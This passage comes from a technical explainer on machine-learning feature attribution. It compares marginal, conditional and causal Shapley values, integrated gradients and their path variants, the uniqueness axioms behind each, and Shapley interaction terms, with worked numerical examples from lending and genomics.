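The equal scores come from poor estimation, and a better estimate of the conditional distribution would remove them. The credit for unused features would remain. In the example with two equal features, the probabilities are exact and x₂ still scores 1/4. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with weights β₁ and β₂, whose features have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ:

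φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If β₁ is zero, feature 1 still scores ρβ₂x₁/2. Correlation also evens out the scores of features that the model does use. If the weights are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the scores are 2 and 3 without correlation, but about 2.5 each at a correlation of 0.99.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not BMI. When they added BMI to the explanation without changing the model, BMI received credit and the other features' scores shrank.

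This also explains a result that Sundararajan and Najmi present as a failure of the linearity axiom. In their example, y scores 22.5 for the model y² and zero for a model that returns the other feature, but only 13.25 for the sum of the two models. But for each separate model, they include only the feature it uses. If both features are included throughout, y scores 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25.

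Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't read can be useful. A lender may leave ethnicity out of its model, but the model may still rely on postcodes that reveal it. As Chen and colleagues point out, a conditional score for ethnicity could expose this, though a simple check of correlations might do so too. The score measures how much knowing someone's ethnicity changes the model's expected output, so it doesn't prove that the model reads ethnicity.

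### What it means to remove a feature

The main argument for marginal removal is that it matches an intervention on some of the model's inputs, which leaves the others with their usual distribution. Janzing and colleagues write this as

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ]

where Y is the model's output and the X's are its inputs, not the applicant's real circumstances. The right-hand side is marginal removal. Heskes and colleagues use the same do-operator but apply it to the real circumstances, which is why their scores can differ.

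Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but filled in the removed features marginally because this was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal approximation is the right quantity, and that attempts to make SHAP more faithful to its original definition make it worse.

They had in mind work such as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For example, someone who knows that an applicant earns a lot shouldn't assume an average repayment record.

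This is difficult because it requires an estimate of the conditional distribution for every set of features. Aas and colleagues tried several methods. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a formula for the conditional distributions. Another weights past cases by how close they are to the input on the kept features. A setting controls how quickly the weights fall with distance, and if they hardly fall at all, the method amounts to marginal removal. The weighting worked well when S had up to about three features, but the normal formula did better for larger sets.

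Both sides ran experiments that seemed to support them, but they measured accuracy against different quantities. Such experiments can show how well software estimates a chosen quantity, but they can't show which quantity to choose. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against exact conditional Shapley values. In their simulations with a linear model and three features, their methods were more accurate than marginal removal once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, on simulated data and on readings from smartphone motion sensors, and found that marginal removal was more accurate. They measured accuracy against each feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is what marginal removal gives for every linear model.

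### Inputs that never occur

The most serious objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of values that don't exist. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, by Frye and colleagues, describes this as splicing data points together. Rozenfeld, who prefers marginal removal, gives the example of a model that uses age and whether someone has a driver's licence. Marginal removal can create a licensed driver who is too young to drive. The model learned nothing about such people, so its output for them may be an accident of training.

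The two equal features show what is at stake. Compare three models, x₁, x₂ and 10x₂ − 9x₁. On every real case they give the same output, because the features are always equal. Their scores at the input (1, 1) are as follows:

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 10x₂ − 9x₁ | −4.5 and 5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Conditional removal can't distinguish the three models because it only uses their outputs on real cases, but marginal removal can because it also uses their outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0). The scores of −4.5 and 5 correctly describe a model whose output changes sharply when only one feature changes. If both features come from the same database entry, one can never change alone, and the large scores would worry people for no reason. But if an applicant can change one field without the other, or a clerk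 can mistype it, the three models would give very different outputs for that application, and the conditional scores would not show this.

One compromise is to restrict marginal removal to the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. The analyst fills in features as before but discards any combination outside this region, which is written M here:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) | (x_S, X_{N∖S}) ∈ M ]

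For two features that are always equal, restricted removal discards (0, 1) and (1, 0) and gives the same scores as conditional removal. The scores differ when the features agree less often. Suppose they agree in 90% of cases, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5% of the data. For the model x₁, conditional removal gives scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Restricted removal gives 1/2 and 0, the same as marginal removal, if M includes the two rare combinations, and 1/4 and 1/4 if M excludes them.

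So a feature that the model ignores gets no credit as long as every combination of feature values is plausible, and the model never receives an implausible input. But someone has to choose how rare a combination must be to count as implausible, and a small change in that threshold can move half of x₁'s credit to an ignored feature. Estimating the boundary of M is also hard when there are many features.

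### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional scores are each right for a different purpose, calling marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data".

Their example of the first purpose is a rejected loan applicant. They trained a model on loans from the website LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because they measured risk on a scale on which the model is linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment also changed only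 the numbers on a form, not anyone's finances.

For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. A Lasso model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, which may not be one that affects the response. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group, and ranking the genes by these scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores.

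Chen and colleagues got about the same benefit more easily by training an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and explaining it with marginal scores. This took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to train a more suitable model than to change how features are removed.

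Conditional removal also gives credit to any gene correlated with one the model uses, even if that gene doesn't affect the response, so attributions that are "true to the data" may not identify causes. Conditional removal helped in this experiment because Lasso had left out some of the genes that drive the response.

### Adding a causal graph of the world

Heskes and colleagues object to both marginal and conditional removal, using the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The season affects the temperature, and the model uses only the temperature. Suppose the model adds 100 rentals per degree, and the temperature is 13°C on one autumn day and one winter day. The average temperature is 11°C over the year, 12°C in autumn and 5°C in winter, so the model predicts 200 rentals above average for both days. Marginal removal credits all 200 to temperature on both days, although 13°C is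 far above the seasonal average only in winter.

Causal removal gives different explanations for the two days:

| Day at 13°C | Score of season | Score of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | +50 | +150 |
| Winter | −300 | +500 |

On the winter day, temperature gets a high score because the day was so warm for the season. Heskes and colleagues divide such scores into direct and indirect effects. A direct effect is how much the average output changes when a feature takes its actual value and the absent features keep their distribution. An indirect effect is how much the average output changes because the distribution of the absent features shifts in response. Season has only an indirect effect here, and marginal removal leaves out indirect effects.

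Conditional removal would give the same scores as causal removal here, but it would also give those scores if the causal direction were reversed. Heskes and colleagues compared four causal graphs that could produce the same correlation: the first feature causing the second, the second causing the first, a shared cause, and a feedback loop. Conditional scores were the same for all four, while causal scores credited the feature the model doesn't read only in the graphs where it affects the other feature.

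Frye and colleagues made a related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, which uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Season then gets the whole −600 on the winter day, and temperature gets +800. This may suit people looking for the root cause of a chain of events. But Heskes and colleagues show that adding an arrow that represents no effect to the graph can change the scores. Their example is a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature normally scores 1/4. With an arrow of zero strength from feature 1 to feature 2, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/2.

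Rozenfeld uses asymmetric values to argue against conditional removal. With two features, the conditional scores are the average of the asymmetric scores for "x₁ causes x₂" and those for "x₂ causes x₁". For the two equal features, the asymmetric scores are 1/2 and 0 in one case and 0 and 1/2 in the other, so the conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions. This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as effects. The argument is weaker against Aas and colleagues, who define v(S) as a guess from partial knowledge, because such a guess can use a correlation without any claim about its cause.

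Causal removal requires a lot of computation as well as causal knowledge, because n features form 2ⁿ sets to intervene on. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* by finding interventions that make no difference. For example, if a model reads only temperature, setting the season has no effect once the temperature is set. Their algorithm groups all sets that must have the same value and computes each value once. For 30 variables in a single causal chain, this leaves 31 values instead of more than a billion. They also prove that checking each variable on its own is enough to tell whether the graph and data determine all the effects needed.

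These savings depend on some variables affecting the outcome only through others. This is common in the setting of Witter and colleagues, who explain outcomes in a causal model of the world. If the outcome is instead the output of a model that takes all n features as direct inputs, each feature has its own arrow to the output. Intervening on some features then never makes intervening on another redundant, so all 2ⁿ values still have to be computed.

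### Causal integrated gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to IG, which scales better to thousands of features. It keeps the straight line from baseline to input but changes which features get credit for the movement along it.

Suppose x₂ causes x₁ in the world. One can write x₁ = c(x₂) + r, where c(x₂) is the value of x₁ expected from x₂, and r is the remainder. As α goes from 0 to 1, part of the change in x₁ comes from c(x₂) and part from r. Ordinary IG credits all of it to x₁. Causal IG credits x₁ only with the part from r:

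score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x₁)(dr/dα) dα

score of x₂ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x₂)(dx₂/dα) dα + ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x₁) c′(x₂)(dx₂/dα) dα

The last integral is the indirect effect of x₂ through x₁. The scores still satisfy completeness. In practice, a separate model learns c from the data, using a causal graph that the analyst supplies.

For the two equal features, c(x₂) is x₂ and r is zero. With the model f = x₁ and a zero baseline, ordinary IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Causal IG reverses these scores, so all the credit goes to x₂, which the model doesn't use.

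Michiels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features. They generated random causal graphs in which each feature had about five links, and made each effect depend on its causes through a linear formula, a curve that levels off, or an interaction. The target was a random weighted sum of a fifth of the features, plus noise, and they trained a Lasso model to predict it.

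They then calculated each feature's true effect, which is how much the model's expected output would change if the feature moved from its baseline value to its input value and everything downstream responded. For 100 inputs, they compared the ranking of these effects with the ranking of the scores, and they repeated the experiment five times. For root features, which have no causes in the graph, causal IG matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close, while ordinary IG and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse. Causal IG also cut the running time from hours to minutes. Its scores missed completeness by 0.14% to 0.20% of the output difference because it approximates the integrals with 100 steps.

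This is good evidence that causal IG can estimate total effects when the graph is right. The benchmark counts indirect effects, which ordinary IG leaves out by design, so the results don't show that ordinary IG misdescribes the model. The comparison with causal Shapley values is uneven for graphs with 464 or more features, because the researchers cut the number of sampled orders from ten to four to save time, which makes the Shapley estimates less accurate. The methods received the true causal formulas in the main test, but causal IG did almost as well when it had to learn them.

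The researchers also applied causal IG to a network that predicts whether a blood cell was exposed to interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses, from the activity of 6,941 genes. Nobody knows the full causal graph, so they built an approximate one from a database of published findings. Causal IG ranked the genes that regulate the response higher than ordinary IG did, while ordinary IG was better at finding the genes whose activity changed most, which are often further downstream. Causal IG got worse when the researchers removed or reversed correct links in the graph, but adding false links did little harm.

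A biologist looking for a gene to target with a drug would want the regulator to receive attribution, even if the network uses only the genes that the regulator controls. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a training scheme would change people's credit scores would want education to receive attribution, even if the lender's model uses income but not education. These attributions would mislead an engineer looking for a fault in the network, or an applicant asking which fields lowered their score. Michiels and colleagues say that their method is not meant for debugging a model.

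### The price of describing the model

Among these value functions, marginal removal is the right choice for finding out how the model responds to its inputs. It never credits a feature that the model ignores, and it needs neither a causal graph nor an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The scores still depend on the data, which supply the values that replace absent features. The main drawback is that some of the outputs it averages may come from inputs that never occur.

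Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by describing the input with independent features, since marginal and conditional removal then agree. For the two equal features, one could use their shared value and the difference between them, x₂ − x₁. Every combination that marginal removal creates is then realistic, because the difference is always zero. But the models x₁, x₂ and 10x₂ − 9x₁ all get the same scores, 1/2 for the shared value and 0 for the difference, so the scores no longer show how the models differ. To find out which of the two original features a model uses, one has to run it on an input where they differ, or look inside it.

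## The path from baseline to input: why Shapley values and integrated gradients differ

For the product model x₁·x₂, baseline Shapley and IG give the same scores whenever they use the same baseline. For many other models, their scores differ even with the same baseline and input, because the two methods follow different paths from the baseline to the input.

### Edges and diagonal

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Baseline Shapley moves one feature all the way to its input value and then the other, following the rectangle's edges. There are two such routes, one for each order, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both. IG moves both features at once, along the diagonal. With n features, the rectangle becomes an n-dimensional box, with n! such routes along its edges and one diagonal from baseline to input.

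A single formula covers both methods. Let γ(t) be a path that leaves the baseline at t = 0 and reaches the input at t = 1. Along this path,

score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is moving. On the diagonal each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − bᵢ, which gives the IG formula. On an edge only one feature moves, so it gets the whole change in output between two corners. That change is its marginal contribution, and running the model at the two corners is enough to find it, without any gradients.

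The scores sum to f(x) − f(b) on every path, so we can't use completeness to choose between paths. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given smooth path, only this formula satisfies a short list of axioms, which leaves the choice of path open.

### A cubic and a minimum

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (5, 1). The output rises from 0 to 216.

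If the path follows the edges and x₁ moves first, x₁ raises the output from 0 to 125, and x₂ then adds 91. If x₂ moves first, it adds 1, and x₁ then adds 215. Baseline Shapley averages the two orders, so it attributes (125 + 215)/2 = 170 to x₁ and (91 + 1)/2 = 46 to x₂.

Points on the diagonal have the form (5α, α). Both gradients are 3(x₁ + x₂)², which equals 108α² at these points and averages 36 along the path. IG multiplies this average by the distance each feature moves, so the attributions are 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂.

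The gap is wider for f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) between the same two points, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the edges, the output stays at 0 until the second feature changes, whichever feature changes first, so Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. Along the diagonal, x₂ is always smaller than x₁, so the output depends only on x₂, and IG gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

Both results describe the model correctly. At the input (5, 1), a small change in x₁ has no effect because x₂ limits the output. But setting either feature to 0 reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a similar minimum function and called the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

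### From edges to diagonal in small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two routes by cutting each feature into m equal increments. With m = 2 in the cubic example, x₁ becomes two increments of 2.5 and x₂ two increments of 0.5. Each increment switches on separately, as its own feature, so each order of the four increments gives a staircase route through a grid inside the rectangle. The Shapley calculation averages over all these orders, and each original feature gets the sum of its increments' scores.

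For the cubic, the calculation gives x₁ a score of 180 − 10/m and x₂ a score of 36 + 10/m:

| Increments per feature | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| Limit (IG) | 180 | 36 |

The same thing happens for every smooth function. When many increments switch on in random order, by the time a fraction t of all of them are on, about a fraction t of each feature's increments are on too, so nearly all the staircases stay close to the diagonal. Each increment of feature i changes that feature by (xᵢ − bᵢ)/m, which changes the output by about ∂f/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)/m. The m increments of feature i are spread evenly along the diagonal, so their contributions add up to xᵢ − bᵢ times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the diagonal, which is the IG score.

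The argument can fail for functions with a crease. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The diagonal runs along the crease x₁ = x₂, where the gradients don't exist, so IG is undefined. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. In the minimum example, the diagonal touches the crease only at its starting point, and the scores do approach those of IG. The score of x₁ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 with two increments per feature and to 1/6 with five.

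IG is therefore a Shapley value too, but one that treats tiny increments as the players instead of whole features.

### Two uniqueness theorems

Besides completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, Baseline Shapley and IG share a fifth axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units or zero point, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores alone. Sundararajan and Najmi state a uniqueness theorem for each method, and the two theorems differ in a single further axiom:

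- Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies these five axioms and demand monotonicity. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature's value in the input must not lower its score.
- IG is the only method that satisfies the five axioms and proportional sharing. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

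The cubic shows that Baseline Shapley can violate proportional sharing. The two features have values 5 and 1, but Baseline Shapley gives them scores of 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. IG gives them 180 and 36, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of their values.

IG violates demand monotonicity on the function min(x₁, x₂). With a zero baseline and x₂ = 1, IG gives x₁ a score of 0.9 when x₁ is 0.9, because x₁ is the smaller input. If x₁ rises to 1.1, x₂ becomes the smaller input and x₁'s score drops to 0. Baseline Shapley's score for x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, prove that IG scores can be this sensitive to the input in networks built from functions whose slope changes abruptly, as most networks are. If the gradient changes only gradually, so do the scores.

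Both theorems come from the economics of cost-sharing. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) proves that no additive method that satisfies dummy can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportional sharing. It also describes a third method, serial cost-sharing, which satisfies demand monotonicity but not scale invariance.

So calling Shapley values "the unique fair method" is justified only if there is a good argument for the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain proportional sharing with the example of investors in one fund. If the payout depends only on the total invested, each investor should receive a share proportional to their stake. They admit that this seems more natural for money than for a model's features. An applicant's age and income, for example, are not amounts of the same thing.

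Together with scale invariance, though, the axiom is useful when a model turns a weighted sum of the features (the score) into a probability, as logistic regression does. Suppose a lender uses such a model to predict default. IG divides the change in probability in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), just as it divides the change in the score, so income's share is the same whether the lender explains the score or the probability. With Baseline Shapley, the shares can differ. But a lender who uses IG may have to explain why one applicant's higher income got less credit than another's lower income when their other features were the same.

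Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour IG in another example, the model x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with a zero baseline and both features equal to 2. Baseline Shapley divides the output equally, which they find naive, while IG divides it 100 to 1 in favour of x₁. But the equal split fits the on-off question, since setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output. The 100 to 1 split fits very small changes, because raising x₁ by 0.01% has about 100 times the effect of raising x₂ by the same percentage. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that it is "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

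The theorems also needed correction. In cost-sharing, greater demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a model's output can fall as a feature increases, and attribution scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the proofs applied cost-sharing results to models without accounting for these differences. One of their counterexamples uses the product model with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). A path through (0, 1) and then (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, even though x₂ and the output are both 0 at the baseline and at the input. The method that uses this path still satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy.

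To exclude such cases, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving features towards their input values never lowers the output, no score may be negative. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature moves away from its input value. Baseline Shapley and IG both belong to this infinite family. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that symmetry narrows the family less than the inventors of IG had thought. Some paths that are not straight also satisfy symmetry, because it only concerns features whose values equal each other in the input and also in the baseline.

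### Paths that bend around the model

On photographs, IG often gives high scores to scattered background pixels. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of this noise to IG's straight-line path. The path from a black image to a photograph of a bird, for example, can cross regions where the gradients for irrelevant pixels are large. These gradients tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they accumulate along the path instead of cancelling out.

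Guided IG chooses its path as it goes. At each step, it picks the 10% of pixels with gradients closest to zero, from among those that haven't yet reached their final values, and moves only those towards the photograph. It moves pixels with large gradients later, because their gradients may have shrunk by then.

Guided IG still satisfies completeness and dummy, since they hold on any path. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave open whether it satisfies linearity, which requires the scores for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their scores, but a small example shows that they don't always. For the model x₁x₂ + 2x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the gradients at the start are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first and adds nothing. Then x₁ moves and gets the whole output of 3. A second model, 2x₂ − 2x₁, has scores of −2 for x₁ and 2 for x₂ on every path, so by linearity the sum of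 the two models should have scores of 1 and 2. That sum is x₁x₂ + 2x₂, for which x₁ moves first, and Guided IG gives 0 and 3. Adding a model with no interaction has moved all the credit for the product x₁x₂ from x₁ to x₂.

A path that can bend can also stray far from the straight line, into images unlike any the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore offer a version with anchors, points where the path must return to the line. They measured how well the attributions separated the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network on everyday photographs, IG scored 0.655 and Guided IG without anchors scored 0.712. On photographs of retinas, used to diagnose an eye disease, IG scored 0.833, while Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below a simple edge detector. With 20 anchors, Guided IG scored 0.863.

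Agreement with people's markings doesn't prove that a network used those pixels. But Guided IG with 20 anchors also did somewhat better than IG on all four networks in a second test, which measured each network's confidence when it was shown only the high-scoring regions.

Other methods bend the path for other reasons. *FRInGe* describes several, including Blur IG, which follows a sequence of copies of the photograph blurred to different degrees, and Manifold IG, which uses a generative model to stay near realistic images. Geodesic IG, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), avoids regions where the explained model's gradients are high. As *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out, the path determines which parts of the model's behaviour enter the explanation. Avoiding high-gradient regions makes the attribution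 maps cleaner, but if the output changes erratically between the baseline and the input, the maps leave that out.

### Which unrealistic inputs each route uses

When the baseline for a photograph is a black image, IG runs the network on dimmed copies of the photograph. Baseline Shapley runs it on images that keep some of the photograph's pixels and make the rest black. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these images less realistic than the dimmed copies, which is plausible for photographs. If the baseline is another photograph, IG uses blends of the two photographs and baseline Shapley uses images that take some pixels from each, and neither kind of image looks like ordinary training data.

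On tabular data, IG can be a worse choice than baseline Shapley. Halfway along IG's path from the baseline to the input, an applicant may have 1.5 children, or a value of 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature such as having a steady job. Baseline Shapley takes each feature's value from either the applicant or the baseline, although the combination may be impossible.

IG depends on the model's behaviour at unrealistic inputs even when every point on its path is realistic. In the data for the earlier model, 10x₂ − 9x₁, the two features are always equal. IG's straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) therefore contains only realistic inputs, whereas Baseline Shapley also evaluates the model at the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Yet both methods give x₁ a score of −9 and x₂ a score of 10. IG uses gradients, which measure the response to changing one feature alone, and even a tiny change of this kind makes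 the features unequal.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, call the diagonal a shortcut that can make the scores of individual features inaccurate. This criticism holds only if the Shapley value is the right answer. Their method combines the routes by copying random patches of the photograph onto the baseline to make collages, using each collage as a baseline for IG, and averaging the scores. The averaged scores no longer sum to the difference in the model's output between the photograph and the original baseline, because Liu and colleagues aim only to get the relative sizes right.

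### When the two methods agree

The path makes no difference for a purely additive model, even if the features have nonlinear effects, because changing one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. The two methods also agree for sums of products in which no feature has a power above one. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that the methods agree for all baselines and inputs exactly when the function is an additive function plus a sum of such products.

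One of their examples is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Both methods attribute about 8.6 of this increase to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Multiplying each change by its gradient at the final values would give a total of 130.5.

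Squaring one factor of a product is enough to make the two methods give different attributions. For x₁·x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature, while IG gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, tested how much this matters for tabular data. They simulated 10,000 cases from an additive formula with five features, trained a neural network on them, and explained 100 predictions using the midpoint of the data as the baseline. The two methods agree exactly on the formula but differed slightly on the network, which only approximates it. On a second formula, with eight features and terms that included a squared factor, a maximum and an absolute value, the methods differed on the formula itself, and the differences on the network were not much larger.

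Feng and colleagues judge the differences "not excessively big" and recommend Baseline Shapley because, unlike IG, it also works on decision trees. That is a reasonable default for a bank that uses both trees and neural networks. But they set no threshold for what counts as big, and even if the methods typically differ little, they can still differ greatly in a case like the minimum. If a lender's model takes the lower of two ratings, an applicant with ratings of 5 and 1 will learn that both contributed equally if the lender uses Baseline Shapley, but that only the lower one counted if it uses IG.

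## Interactions between features

When each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the product model x₁·x₂ is an AND model, which returns 1 only if both features are present. An OR model returns 1 if at least one is present. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both models. For each order in which the features can be switched on, all the credit goes to the second feature in the AND model and to the first in the OR model. IG also gives each feature 1/2 in the OR model if OR is written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

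Removing one feature from the input (1, 1) lowers the AND model's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the OR model's output at 1. Suppose one lender gives a 60-point bonus to applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, while a second lender gives it to applicants who have either. For an applicant with both, the job and the record would get the same attribution scores at each lender. If the applicant lost the job, they would lose the bonus at the first lender but keep it at the second.

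### Interaction terms

The interaction term of a set of features T, written m(T), is the part of their joint effect that smaller sets within T don't already account for:

m(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T| − |S|} v(S)

For a single feature, this is the change from adding it to the baseline, v({1}) − v(∅). For a pair, it is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The table also includes the averaging model (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has the same Shapley values.

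| Model | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1, 2}) | Loss when one feature is removed from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The positive pair term in the AND model means that the features' joint effect on the output is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The negative pair term in the OR model corrects for counting the same effect twice.

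Game theorists call these terms dividends. As Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, explain, v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all the sets T inside S, including the empty set. Someone with the full list of terms can therefore work out the output for every combination of present and absent features. The Shapley value compresses that list:

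φᵢ = Σ_{T ∋ i} m(T) / |T|

Shapley values split every interaction term equally among its members. If a model has only one nonzero term, m(T), its output changes by m(T) when the last member of T joins. Each member is last in 1/|T| of the orders, so each gets m(T)/|T|. Any other model is a sum of such models, and Shapley values are linear, so the same split applies to each of its terms. In the AND model each feature gets 0 + 1/2, and in the OR model each gets 1 − 1/2.

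The effect of removing feature i from the full input is also a sum over the sets that contain i, but without dividing each term by |T|. This gives 0 + 1 for AND and 1 − 1 for OR, as in the last column of the table. The effect of adding feature i to the baseline is just m({i}). With two features, the Shapley value lies between these two effects, and equals both only when there is no interaction.

Terms of opposite sign can also cancel within one feature's score. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues describe an admissions model with only two features, gender g, which is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and department d, which is 1 or −1. The model admits an applicant if g + d − 2gd is above zero, so a woman who applies to department 1 gets an output of 0 and is rejected. If g and d are independent and average zero, marginal removal gives her interaction terms of 1 for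 gender, 1 for department and −2 for the pair. Each feature's Shapley value is its own term plus half the pair's, which is zero, although the model would have admitted a man who applied to the same department.

### Interactions depend on the baseline

For the product model at (1, 1) with the baseline (b₁, b₂), the terms are

m({1}) = (1 − b₁)b₂

m({2}) = b₁(1 − b₂)

m({1, 2}) = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

With a zero baseline, the pair term is the entire output. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), each of the three terms is 1/4. With (0, 1), the pair term is zero and feature 1 has a term of 1. The effect of x₁ in this model always depends on x₂, but the pair term doesn't reflect this with the baseline (0, 1) because x₂ is the same in the baseline and the input.

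Swapping the input and the baseline also changes the terms. When an applicant with a steady job and a clean record is compared with someone who has neither, the AND bonus gives 0 points for each feature and 60 for their interaction. When the comparison is reversed, the terms are −60, −60 and +60, because lacking either feature is enough to lose the whole bonus. The same rule makes the features seem complementary in the first comparison and redundant in the second, so a claim that two features "reinforce" each other is incomplete without the baseline.

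### Why there are several interaction indices

With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 interaction terms, not counting the empty set's, which is more than a million for 20 features. An interaction index scores only sets up to a chosen size, called its order, and needs a rule for handling the terms of larger sets. At order 1, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the natural extensions of these axioms don't determine a unique rule at higher orders. Each index therefore relies on a further condition to determine its rule.

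The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of the three in common use. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived it from linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive condition. For a pair, the condition sets the score equal to one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In terms of m, the score of a set S is the sum of m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over every set T that contains S. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole change in output, so the total usually no longer equals that change once the pair scores are added.

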